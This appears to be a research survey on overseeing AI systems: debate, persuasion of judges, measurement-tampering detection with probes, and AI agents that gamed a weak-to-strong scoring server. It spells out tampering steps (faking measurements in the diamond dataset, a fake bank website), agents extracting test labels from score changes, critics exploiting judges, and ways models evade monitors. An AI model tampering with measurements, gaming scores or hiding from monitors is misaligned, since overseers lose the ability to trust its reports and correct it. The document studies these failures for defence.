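In a simpler form of debate, one model proposes an answer and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this with five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. With three pairs, the judge was clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones than it was under open consultancy. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected barely changed. This is encouraging, because tampering errors are also failures marked as passes. But the wrong answers here were ordinary mistakes, and the judge could see everything it needed to check them.

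The critic made no difference in the other two pairs. It was no better than the judge at classifying answers, and the judge tended to summarize its objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a critic plausibly helps only if it provides information that the judge lacks and can confirm.

Better verdicts matter most when a model trains on them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, using a smaller Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. Without debate, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. In the debate version, the model also learned to act as a critic that argued against each solution. If six of the judge's eight votes on a problem favoured the solution, its author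 received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. This is useful because developers without correct answers would not know when to stop training.

Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on correct answers. The researchers describe this as recovering 45% of the performance gap, measured from the model trained without debate. If the gap is measured from the judge's own accuracy at solving the problems, 66.7%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.76 with debate and 0.56 without.

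However, the critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain itself. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In a debate, one player gains when the judge accepts a wrong answer and the other gains when the judge rejects a right one, so developers have to look for interference in both directions.

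### Where could a debater tamper?

A dishonest debater could corrupt the evidence both sides quote, alter the transcript the judge reads, or manipulate the judge. In the detective trial, the debater could forge a letter in the story, delete the opponent's best speech, or win the judge over with empty rhetoric.

| Trial | Evidence | Transcript | Judge's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Fixed story; debaters told not to invent facts | Debaters could only add speeches | Deliberately manipulated |
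| Carro and colleagues | No shared source text; debaters made their own claims | Debaters could only add speeches | Open to persuasion |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Fixed problem and a visible answer | Debaters could only add speeches | Open to persuasion |
| Kenton and colleagues | Fixed problem and a visible solution | Players could only add text | Open to persuasion, with a reward for succeeding |

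All four trials therefore test whether a judge can resist bad arguments, but not whether debate works when the evidence or the transcript is corrupt. Debaters can also disobey an instruction not to invent facts. Experimenters could prevent this by having software check every quotation against the source. Debaters could then quote selectively but not forge evidence, so the trial would measure persuasion on a difficult question without testing the effect of corrupt evidence.

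This omission matters for overseeing agents. Suppose two debaters argue about whether an agent's program works, and both quote a test log. If the agent edited the tests, a quotation checker would still mark both quotes as accurate, even though the log is misleading.

### How easily are judges misled?

Liu and colleagues directly measured how much manipulation sways judges. They rewrote one side's speeches to anchor the judge on early information, include logical fallacies, use more jargon or run longer. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect. Across 369 human judges, these tactics shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise have split evenly, about 59% would choose the rewritten side.

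At least some of these errors count as tampering, because the judge would have reached the right verdict without the rhetoric. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none of them the other way, so a typical attempt at manipulation might achieve less. But nobody had trained these debaters to win, so trained debaters might achieve more. None of the four tactics had a statistically significant effect on its own.

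A judge can also go wrong without being manipulated, by trusting the AI too much. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that a model was usually but not always right. In their first study, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, then discussed them with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's original answers. Half of them also read arguments for both possible answers. These arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but they did help when the model was wrong.

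In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions to investigate that GPT-4 had written. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, while ten people who researched the questions without AI help averaged 73%. After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Evidently, people can still use independent evidence mainly to confirm what they already believe.

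Recchia and colleagues also suggest that participants in the sandwiching experiments of Bowman and colleagues may have succeeded by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, instead of by catching its mistakes. On the MMLU questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The strategy of deferring only on unfamiliar questions becomes less useful as models come to know everything their judges know.

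More persuasive systems will presumably make misplaced trust worse. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

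The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. With these limits, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

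These conversations had no opponent and no correct answer, so we cannot tell from them how often an AI system would convince a debate judge of a false answer. Most of the effect faded within five to ten months, but this would help little in a debate, where the judge usually gives a verdict straight away. These results make the word limits that Kenton and colleagues used seem more sensible, though such limits restrict good arguments as well as bad ones.

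### An opponent with a reason to look

One could reply that debate provides what these listeners lacked. If one debater relies on an edited test, pointing this out may be the other's easiest way to win. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports preliminary evidence, from debates on subjective questions, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The debate training by Kenton and colleagues also suggests that an opponent can keep a judge reliable under pressure that would otherwise gradually make it less reliable.

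A critic needs access to the same raw evidence. If it sees only a log in which every test passes, it has nothing to object to. If it can run the original tests on a clean machine, it can show when the program fails, and the judge can repeat the demonstration. This access is easy to provide in mathematics, because the critic can check the solution on the page. When an agent can edit files, the critic may need the full history of the agent's actions and a copy of the environment that the agent never touched.

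The judge must also be able to check the accusation. A critic rewarded for winning has a reason to allege tampering even when none occurred. If the judge cannot tell real accusations from invented ones, the critic's incentive to report tampering helps very little.

Finally, the debaters must not share a blind spot. Carro and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues used the same model on both sides, which keeps the contest equal but means both sides may miss the same tricks. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate between copies of a model acting as judges, where 0 means the errors are independent. The correlation was at least 0.94 for one small Qwen model and at least 0.66 for models from MiniMax. Using different models may not solve the problem, because mixed panels also did worse than they would have with independent errors. This evidence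 is indirect because the study tested judges rather than debaters.

In the earlier example of repeated training, a blind spot matters more than the average detection rate. Honest attempts passed 42% of the time, and 1% of attempts initially involved tampering. Suppose debate catches 60% of tampering and leaves the honest pass rate unchanged. If each case of tampering has the same 60% chance of being caught, tampering passes 40% of the time, slightly less often than honest work, and falls to about 0.6% of attempts after ten rounds. If debate instead always catches some kinds of tampering, which make up 60% of the initial cases, and never catches the others, those others grow to about 96% of attempts after ten rounds.

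### Mistakes that collect where nobody looks

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Irving co-wrote, similarly argues that using human approval to train AI agents that do safety research removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the agents are not plotting anything. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the earlier evidence that training on human approval can teach models to mislead their raters.

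It also implies that testing reviewers on ordinary mistakes will overstate how well they do once a model has been trained against them. A judge who catches 90% of errors in a random sample may catch far fewer of the errors left after many rounds of selection against that judge.

The paper also considers how to combine evidence. Someone deciding whether a new model is safe will have to weigh many experiments, which may share assumptions, methods and the AI system that ran them. These experiments can all fail together, like several checks that read from one editable file. If ten of them rely on one measurement, and there is a 5% chance that someone has corrupted it to make every model look safe, there is at least a 5% chance that all ten will wrongly indicate that a dangerous model is safe. Even if a separate debate about each experiment found no flaw in its reasoning, the decision could still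 be badly wrong.

Debate can break a claim into smaller ones, and it works best when the conclusion follows logically from the parts. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that no existing method satisfactorily handles parts that are uncertain and correlated. One of its suggestions is to have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new results that capture what it showed, so people have less to check. This could reduce hidden connections, but it would not help if the original measurements were false, because the new results would be designed to match them.

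Debaters could instead argue about whether anyone could have tampered with the shared measurement. This question is narrower than whether a model is safe, and an opponent with access to the raw evidence might be able to settle it.

### Asking for critiques instead of verdicts

A weak supervisor may be able to comment usefully on an answer it cannot judge. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, had a small model comment on a larger model's answers, which the larger model then revised. The critic could simply suggest checking a special case or a missing condition. On a set of difficult competition mathematics problems, the larger model's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, although the critic answered only 40.0% correctly on its own.

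Some of the benefit probably came from having a second try. On a test of following instructions, the researchers gave the model 16 attempts at each task and counted it as a success if any attempt was right. The model succeeded on 77.8% of tasks without revision, 90.8% with the critic's comments, and 88.0% when the researchers deliberately chose harmful comments. On science questions, however, harmful comments cancelled the whole gain.

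The critic gives no verdict, so a model has none to corrupt at this stage. But Jin and colleagues also trained the larger model to answer as if it had received the comments, using only comments that seemed relevant and led to a correct revised answer. This filter requires some way to decide which answers are correct, which in a coding task might be a set of tests that the model can edit. A comment such as "make sure the tests pass" could then lead the model to change the tests, and the filter would keep the comment as a good example.

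## Detecting tampering from a model's internal representations

Debate and critique depend on someone spotting the tampering from outside the model. But a model that correctly predicts the result of an edited test may also represent internally that the program is broken. Researchers could try to read this from the model's activations, even when nobody can follow what the model did. Roger and colleagues built four datasets to test this idea in 2023. Their scalable oversight experiments are among the few designed around tampering with the labels rather than the supervisor's ignorance.

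### Cases, measurements and hidden labels

Each case has a text describing some actions, several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome, and a correct label for whether the outcome happened. A detection method can use the texts and the measurements. The researchers keep the correct labels for scoring and for training a comparison model that shows how well a method could do with full information.

In the trusted set, every measurement matches the correct label. These are the easy cases, which people understand well enough to rule out tampering. In the untrusted set, some measurements are wrong, and the method has no labels showing which. A developer might get two such sets by training a model to imitate human demonstrations and then improving it with reinforcement learning. People can follow what the model does in the first stage but perhaps not in the second.

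The score is again an AUROC, and it measures how well a method separates real positives from fake positives. All the measurements are positive in both groups, but the outcome happened only in the real positives. A method that used only the measurements would therefore score 0.5.

Negative cases don't count towards the score. Roger and colleagues argue that rejecting good work that looks bad does little harm, because it only encourages work that both is good and looks good. Accepting bad work that looks good, by contrast, rewards tampering.

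### A diamond in a vault

The first dataset consists of short Python programs based on a scenario from a 2021 report on how to find out what a model knows, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. A vault is a list that starts with one item, a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run code, and the outcome of interest is whether the list still contains a diamond afterwards. The three measurements check whether the shiniest item is as shiny as a diamond, whether the hardest item is as hard as one, and whether the vault's printed description mentions one.

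In a simple real positive, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list. The robber takes the last item, which is the glass, so the diamond is safe and all three measurements are correct. A fake positive takes more work:

1. The protector replaces the function that reports shine with one that always gives the diamond's value.
2. It puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the list.
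3. It changes the printed description so that it always mentions a diamond.
4. The robber takes the last item, which is the diamond.

All three measurements are positive, but the vault contains only a rock. If the protector had skipped the third step, the description would have shown the rock and the measurements would have been inconsistent.

Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy templates and 76 hard ones for such actions. The easy templates never produce a fake positive, but the hard ones can. The 5,000 trusted training cases use only easy templates, and half of these cases end with the diamond in the vault. The 20,000 untrusted cases use both easy and hard templates.

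| Untrusted case | Diamond in the vault? | Measurements | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real positive | Yes | All positive | 8,000 (40%) |
| Fake positive | No | All positive | 2,000 (10%) |
| Fully negative | No | All negative | 7,000 (35%) |
| Mixed | Almost always no | Some positive, some negative | 3,000 (15%) |

A developer who trusted the measurements would therefore accept 10,000 untrusted cases and be wrong about a fifth of them. The researchers made eight versions of the dataset, each missing a random quarter of the hard templates, to check that the results did not depend on a few tricks.

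The test set excludes cases where the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without it, for instance because the protector both guarded the diamond and faked its shine. These cases made up half of the generated data. The scores therefore don't measure how a detector treats interference that leaves the label true.

### The other three datasets

The second dataset contains stories by GPT-4 about an AI system that must earn a certain profit by a deadline. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by visiting the bank's website, phoning the bank and checking the transactions. In a fake positive, the AI system might build a copy of the bank's website instead of earning the money. The researchers made the task harder by including stories in which the system earns real money by hacking or forgery, which can be mistaken for tampering.

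The text properties dataset is convoluted. Each case gives a passage and a list of rules such as "if the text is technical, add a rant". The last rule adds three things: joy, predictions and a reference to a film. The method must determine whether the last rule applies, and the measurements check whether the rewritten passage contains those three things. Other rules can add something similar, such as excitement or an action film, which produces a fake positive.

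Function correctness is the most realistic dataset. The method must determine whether a program works, and the measurements are the results of its tests. One fake positive is a program that should add two numbers but doubles the first one instead. It passes because the only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

By the definition used here, that is a weak test rather than tampering. The researchers treat the dataset as an analogy for a model that can predict how people will test it, so they show the model the tests. But the measurements are insufficient even without interference, which affects how the results should be interpreted.

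### How the techniques work

Roger and colleagues started from fairly small language models, from a 350-million-parameter code model for the diamond data to a 7-billion-parameter model for text properties. They trained each model to predict every measurement and also whether all the measurements would be positive. For a case $x$ with $k$ measurements, training minimizes

$$\text{BCE}\big(f_0(x), a\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{BCE}\big(f_i(x), m_i\big)$$

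averaged over the trusted and untrusted cases. Here $m_i$ is the result of measurement $i$, $f_i(x)$ is the model's prediction of it, $a$ is 1 if all the measurements are positive and 0 otherwise, and $f_0(x)$ is the prediction of $a$. BCE is cross-entropy for yes-or-no predictions. We can call the result the measurement predictor.

The measurement predictor is one of two simple baselines. It is trained to give fake positives a high score, so it can separate them from real ones only if it happens to be less confident about them. The other baseline is a model trained on the trusted set alone to predict $a$. It works only if the model learns to detect the diamond instead of predicting the measurements.

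Most of the other techniques keep the measurement predictor fixed and fit a linear probe to its activations. They differ in which cases the probe trains on and what it predicts.

| Technique | Diamond cases used to fit it | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted-set probe | 5,000 trusted | Whether all measurements are positive |
| Evidence probe | 5,000 trusted, 3,000 mixed | Whether the measurements agree |
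| Dirtiness probe | 2,500 trusted positives, 10,000 untrusted all-positive | Which set the case came from |
| Probe after concept erasure | 5,000 trusted, after an erasure that uses the untrusted set | Whether all measurements are positive |

The evidence probe, which Roger and colleagues call "probing for evidence of tamper", uses cases where tampering partly failed. If some measurements are positive and others negative, something probably interfered with them. The probe learns to distinguish these mixed cases from trusted ones, and the researchers apply it to cases where all the measurements are positive. It never trains on a fake positive, so it works only if successful tampering looks similar to failed tampering inside the model.

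The dirtiness probe relies on the cruder assumption that fake positives look less like trusted cases than real positives do. It learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, even though four-fifths of the untrusted ones are real.

Probing after concept erasure first removes what the model knows about the measurements. The researchers average the activations over untrusted cases where all measurements are positive, subtract the average over the other untrusted cases, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives a direction $n$ that points from "some measurement fails" to "all measurements pass". They then remove that direction from every activation vector $h$:

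$$\pi(h) = h - \langle h, n\rangle\, n$$

If the activations had only two coordinates and $n$ pointed along the first, erasing $n$ would turn (3, 2) into (0, 2). A probe trained on the trusted cases can no longer use the erased direction, so it must rely on something else that predicts success in those cases. The researchers hope that this is the diamond.

Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole model. Suppose the model separately computes whether the diamond is there and whether there are signs of tampering, then combines the two to predict $a$, whether all measurements are positive. It learns to use the signs of tampering from fake positives, because nothing else explains why those measurements passed. Exclusion fine-tuning therefore does not train the model to predict $a$ on untrusted cases where every measurement is positive, but still trains it to predict their individual measurements.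 This should remove the link from tampering to $a$ while keeping the link from the diamond, which the model needs for the trusted cases.

### Results

| Dataset | AUROC for predicting individual measurements | Techniques that beat the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.97 | Evidence probe, dirtiness probe, concept erasure, exclusion fine-tuning |
| Generated stories | 0.92 | Evidence probe, dirtiness probe, concept erasure |
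| Text properties | 0.84 | Evidence probe, dirtiness probe |
| Function correctness | About 0.8 | None |

On the diamond data, Roger and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.93 for the evidence probe, 0.91 for the dirtiness probe and 0.89 for exclusion fine-tuning. The evidence probe was also the best technique on the stories and text properties. On the stories, the trusted-set probe, which was trained only on clean cases, had an AUROC well below 0.5, meaning that it tended to rank fake positives above real ones.

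The paper is inconsistent about how close its techniques came to a probe trained on the correct labels. In the results section, the researchers write that no technique came close on the diamond data, and they report a large gap on the stories too. But they list four techniques as close on the diamond data in their summary table, and they write in the discussion that the best techniques almost match the probe on both datasets. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the evidence probe scored at most 0.07 below the probe trained on correct labels on the diamond data. Whether that counts as close depends on what the detector is for.

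If the scores of real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.93, a developer would have to reject about a third of the real positives to let through only 5% of the fake ones. Of the 10,000 untrusted cases with all-positive measurements, roughly 5,400 real positives and 100 fake ones would remain, so the share of fakes would fall from 20% to about 2%. That would be a large improvement for cleaning training data, but much less reassuring if a single missed case could be a disaster.

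The developer would also have to choose the cut-off without correct labels. Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the scores on the diamond data, treated the lower one as the fake positives, and aimed to let 5% of them through. The actual rates were 3.8% for the evidence probe and 3.5% for the dirtiness probe. They warn that choosing a cut-off may be harder on real data, where different kinds of tampering could form separate clusters.

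The diamond result also held up on actions the model had not seen in training. But it barely changed when the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, which suggests the model was mostly relying on patterns in the generated data instead of its knowledge of code. The result is therefore weaker evidence about a model that understands its own tampering. The researchers also used the correct labels to choose which techniques to present in the main part of the paper, so those techniques probably look somewhat better than a developer's first guesses would.

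In one variation on the stories, the researchers added a passage to each one stating whether the auditor would find inconsistencies or other evidence of tampering. The evidence probe stopped working, apparently because it had learned to predict whether the auditor would notice something rather than whether anyone had tampered. The two differ exactly when tampering succeeds. Retraining the whole model worked much better, with some versions scoring between 0.90 and 0.95. The added passage is unrealistic, as Roger and colleagues acknowledge, but a capable model trying to fool an auditor would presumably also track whether the auditor would notice.

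Asking a language model directly whether there had been tampering would work on at least some of the datasets, and GPT-4's answer to such a question is the "correct" label for the stories. The researchers didn't rely on this method because they expect it to fail when a model understands a situation better than people do. A model trained on human text may then give the answer that people would believe. As a substitute for that situation, they fine-tuned small models to predict measurements. This is reasonable, but it means the experiments used models too weak to carry out the tampering described in the data.

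### Later experiments

Few researchers seem to have reused these datasets. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, reran the evidence probe on two of them, with eight random starts each. It scored 0.985 on the diamond data and 0.961 on the stories, compared with the 0.95 and 0.86 they cite from the original paper. They suspect that the difference comes from chance variation in training the measurement predictor, and they caution against comparing the figures directly. The gap of 0.10 on the stories suggests that small differences between techniques don't mean much.

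The trusted cases fit two rules, so their own method, ACE, trains two classifiers. Both have to be right on the trusted set, but ACE pushes them to disagree about some of the untrusted cases, in the hope that one will learn to track the diamond and the other the measurements. For each untrusted case, it calculates the probability that the first classifier answers "no" and the second "yes". If the first gives a 40% chance of "yes" and the second 70%, this probability is 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.42. ACE picks the cases where it is highest and trains the classifiers to disagree about them more confidently.

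ACE came within 0.01 of the evidence probe on the diamond data, and on the stories it clearly beat the baselines but not the evidence probe. This is impressive because ACE used none of the untrusted measurements. A method that doesn't rely on mixed cases might still work against a model that never leaves evidence of a failed attempt. However, ACE needs an estimate of how often the two rules disagree. Daniels and colleagues set the minimum at 10%, about the true share of fake positives, which a developer would not know. The classifiers can also learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

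Other researchers have tried to flag cases where a model's internal processing looks unusual, without using measurements. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested this on "quirky" models like those described earlier, which are accurate for Alice and systematically wrong for Bob. It trained the detectors on easy examples and tested them on hard ones. In the original test, a detector could succeed using the name alone, so EleutherAI wrote a harder version with many Alice-like and Bob-like names.

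*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports uneven results. On one language dataset, a detector reached an AUROC of 0.81 with a model from Mistral but only 0.57 with one from Meta, and several other detectors performed close to chance. The quirky models make mistakes on cue and don't interfere with any measurements, so they are only loosely comparable to models that tamper. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that bad behaviour will stand out just because it has a different internal cause.

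### Why tampering might be easier to handle than other label errors

In December 2023, the Redwood researchers argued in *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* that a reliable method for detecting tampering is considerably more likely to exist than one for dealing with wrong labels in general. Their argument has three parts.

The first assumption is that the measurements would be good enough if nobody tampered with them. If untampered measurements are always right, every wrong one results from tampering, so a method only needs to detect tampering. A general method would have to handle many unrelated kinds of error, such as those a supervisor may make when judging a proof they cannot understand.

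The argument also relies on failed tampering leaving evidence. If two cameras watch the diamond and a model hacks only one, their footage will disagree. When honest work goes badly, the measurements are consistently bad and show no signs of interference. Roger and colleagues think a clumsy version of any kind of tampering would be reasonably likely to leave evidence. Training the evidence probe on clumsy versions is meant to teach it to recognize skilful ones.

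Finally, in a real positive, all the measurements are positive because the diamond is in the vault, whereas in a fake positive, the model has tampered with them to make each one positive. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* makes the same point about a convincing fake video, which looks coherent because someone designed it to.

Roger and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary analyst who understands only how the measurement predictor works on trusted cases. The analyst studies how it predicts the first measurement, then guesses the others. In a real positive, the analyst recognizes the part of the computation that represents the diamond and expects the other measurements to be positive too. In a fake positive, the first measurement is positive for some unfamiliar reason, so the analyst cannot tell what the others will be. The case is suspicious because the measurements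 all agree and the analyst cannot explain why.

All this concerns how tampering works in the world, but a detector only has access to a model's activations. The argument therefore also assumes that a model trained to predict measurements will reproduce these differences internally. The model might instead predict each measurement separately without ever computing whether the diamond is there, or it might represent the diamond differently on hard cases than on trusted ones. Roger and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and describe their view as quite speculative.

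The experiments fit the argument fairly well. The researchers judge that in the diamond data and the stories, mixed cases are strong evidence of tampering and measurements agree because of a shared cause. Measurements in the text properties dataset have a shared cause too, but they can also disagree by chance. The function correctness dataset lacks the evidence of failed tampering and may also lack the shared cause. The techniques worked best on the first two datasets, less well on text properties, and failed on function correctness.

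But the datasets also rank in the same order by how well the models could predict the measurements. Even with the correct labels, the model did poorly on function correctness. Four datasets are too few to tell whether the techniques failed there because that dataset lacked the right structure or because the task was too hard for the model. Roger and colleagues also say this is unclear.

There is also little evidence that the techniques work for the reasons that motivated them. Exclusion fine-tuning was supposed to use the shared cause of the measurements, but a simpler version that dropped the untrusted all-positive cases scored 0.90 on the diamond data, close to the full version's 0.89. The researchers conclude that their explanation probably does not account for the result. ACE did nearly as well as the evidence probe on the diamond data without using mixed cases. This is encouraging for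 building a working detector, but it weakens the case that failed tampering is what makes the problem tractable.

### Does training against a detector teach evasion?

One commenter on the post objects that penalizing detected tampering trains a model both not to tamper and not to get caught, and that a sufficiently capable model will eventually get more reward from evading detection. The developer could avoid this by using the detector only to monitor the finished model, not to train it. But another commenter thinks that detecting bad behaviour in a finished model is less than 5% of the problem, and that the rest is producing a model that does not behave badly.

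A defender of the approach replies that the detector examines the model's internal reasons for predicting a good rating. A model could evade a human rater by changing what the rater sees, but to evade the detector it would have to predict a good rating because of tampering while processing the case as though the rating were earned. The defender hopes that predictions based on tampering and predictions based on earned ratings differ enough internally for a fixed technique to separate them, however capable the model becomes.

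The experiments so far cannot show whether a detector would still work on a model trained to evade it, because every dataset was fixed in advance and no model was rewarded for getting past the detector. Roger and colleagues list this among the main limitations of their work. When training penalizes what a monitor sees in a model's written reasoning, the model can learn to hide it. Activations are harder for a model to control than written reasoning, but training changes them too, and training against a detector would favour any tampering the detector missed.

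As with debate, a detector's blind spot could undo its benefit over repeated training, and false alarms add to the danger. In the earlier example, suppose the detector rejects a third of honest passes and 95% of tampering, and the other 5% is a kind of tampering it always misses. If 1% of attempts tamper at first, the missed kind makes up only one attempt in 2,000. But honest attempts now pass 28% of the time instead of 42%, so the missed kind grows about 3.6-fold each round relative to honest work. It reaches about 22% of attempts after five rounds and 99% after ten.

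The evidence probe also needs examples of failed tampering to learn from. A model in training receives no reward when its measurements disagree, so it will stop producing such cases, either by no longer tampering or by tampering more successfully. The probe would then have to rely on old examples of clumsier tampering. To get new ones, Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, which should be easier than fooling every measurement, or that developers could train a copy of the model to tamper in a safe environment. Nobody knows yet whether a probe trained on such examples would detect the original model's tampering.

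### When manipulation shades into wanted behaviour

Under the defender's proposal, developers would let a model take thousands of actions and compile a report on all their effects, such as changes to a codebase, a bank balance or the materials that enter and leave a factory. Human raters would judge the report, and the detector would lower the reward if the model had tampered with any part of the process, including the raters' feelings about the report.

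The last part is the hardest. Hacking a camera is quite unlike protecting a diamond, but there is no clear point at which explaining a result well becomes manipulating the reader, as discussed earlier under boundary cases. One critic goes further and argues that training would discourage a model from developing an internal distinction between the two. A model that gets a lower reward whenever it represents its behaviour as tampering does better by not representing it that way. The most rewarding behaviour would then have most of the effects of tampering but fall just outside the developers' definition.

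The same critic accepts that this matters less where people can supervise a model effectively, because tampering would gain the model little and have a good chance of being discovered. The defender agrees that the approach is meant for situations where tampering earns more reward and people cannot understand the model's actions. But the only examples of manipulation come from cases that people did understand, so the detector would have to generalize from those.

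Disagreement between human raters would also be weak evidence of manipulation. If one camera shows a diamond and another doesn't, something has gone wrong, but two raters who disagree about an essay probably just have different opinions. The text properties data contained similar chance disagreements, and there the evidence probe helped but remained far from the ceiling. These techniques therefore seem likely to work better for detecting tampering with files, sensors and bank accounts than for detecting flattery of human raters.

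### Tasks without enough good measurements

The argument assumes measurements that are correct whenever nobody tampers with them, which Roger and colleagues think developers can get for many tasks. In their example of a power plant run by AI systems, the most likely failures are concrete and show up quickly, such as hacking the electricity meters, or buying electricity and reselling it instead of generating any. The measurements don't have to come from separate devices, because a single video recording contains enough detail to be inconsistent with itself.

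The researchers acknowledge several limits. Developers have to reward a model soon after it acts, in most cases probably within a week, so they can only measure short-term effects. The outcomes must be concrete enough for people to recognize, and measuring them several times may be expensive. The researchers give AI safety research as an example of a task that fails these conditions. If people can recognize a complete solution but are very bad at judging the intermediate steps, even a perfect tampering detector would not reveal that a model was avoiding good research.

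This objection seems to me the most serious of the three, because better detectors would not answer it. The available measurements are poor for many of the tasks that motivate scalable oversight, such as judging a long argument or an unfamiliar scientific claim. Function correctness is a small example, since its tests were too weak to identify a correct program even when nobody had tampered with them. No detection technique beat the baselines on that task.

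The Redwood researchers don't claim to cover such tasks. They describe the general problem as strictly more valuable to solve, but chose tampering because it is both important and tractable. They also think it plausible that very simple methods, such as asking a model and relying on it to generalize from cases people understand, will work even for quite powerful models. They study detectors now because those methods might fail and an alternative could take a long time to find.

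## When the experiment's own score can be gamed

Roger and colleagues could tell that their detectors had failed on function correctness only because they had kept a set of correct labels that no model could influence. All the experiments described so far rely on held-out labels like these. When the training labels are bad, they let researchers see the damage. For example, a student that copies its supervisor's flaws gets a PGR of 0, as EleutherAI notes.

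Tampering with the held-out labels is worse. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, a student that learned to predict the tampering was right 80% of the time, while one that learned the true rule would have been right every time. If the held-out labels were tampered with in the same way, the first student would match all of them and the second only 80%. The researchers would choose the wrong student and couldn't detect the mistake from the scores.

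Even correct test labels lose their value if information about them reaches whoever is choosing the method. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write benchmarks for testing other agents, and an AI reviewer check each version. In one run, a model scored 100 on each of the first three versions, although the first failed all five of the reviewer's criteria and the third failed two. The reviewer also found a benchmark whose answers had leaked into files that the test-takers could read. The scores alone could not have exposed this leak, because an easy test produces the same perfect scores.

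### Nine agents searching for a better method

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) describes an automated search for better weak-to-strong methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on training a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, using labels from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion. Each agent had its own workspace and could share findings and code with the others. It could also send its predictions for the test cases to a remote server, which returned a PGR.

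The three tasks were choosing the better of two chat replies, judging solutions to mathematics problems, and judging whether programs were correct. On the chat task, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and model access.

The researchers had tried to make the score hard to game. They removed the correct labels for both training and test cases from the agents' workspaces, and they ensured that memorized pretraining data would not be enough to solve the tasks. For the coding task, they made correct and incorrect programs equally common at every level of difficulty, so that an agent could not do well by assuming that hard problems had wrong solutions. They also collected programs from a variety of language models, so that an agent could not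 infer correctness from one model's style.

The agents gamed the score anyway.

| What agents did | Task | Where the answers came from |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the most common answer to each problem | Mathematics | A pattern in the dataset |
| Grouped programs by which model had probably written them | Coding | A pattern in the dataset |
| Ran the programs on tests | Coding | The test results |
| Trained with many random seeds and kept the best-scoring model | Any | Partly luck on the test cases |
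| Worked out some test labels from changes in the score | Any task with two possible answers | The scoring server |

The first three are reward hacking but not tampering, since nobody interfered with the scoring. Running a program is a good way to find out whether it works, but PGR is supposed to measure how much a student gains from weak supervision, and these agents needed neither the weak supervisor nor the student's own judgment. Working out labels from the score is much closer to tampering, because it uses the scoring server as a source of answers.

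Keeping the best random seed is harder to classify. A seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples, and human researchers also try several. But the best score out of many is partly luck. Suppose every run is equally good, and chance makes the measured PGR vary around its true value in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the best score would be too high by 0.08 with 10 runs, 0.13 with 100, and 0.16 with 1,000. In the most extreme case that Wen and colleagues saw, an agent used its luckiest model to train the next generation of models and repeated the process, so information about the test cases could accumulate.

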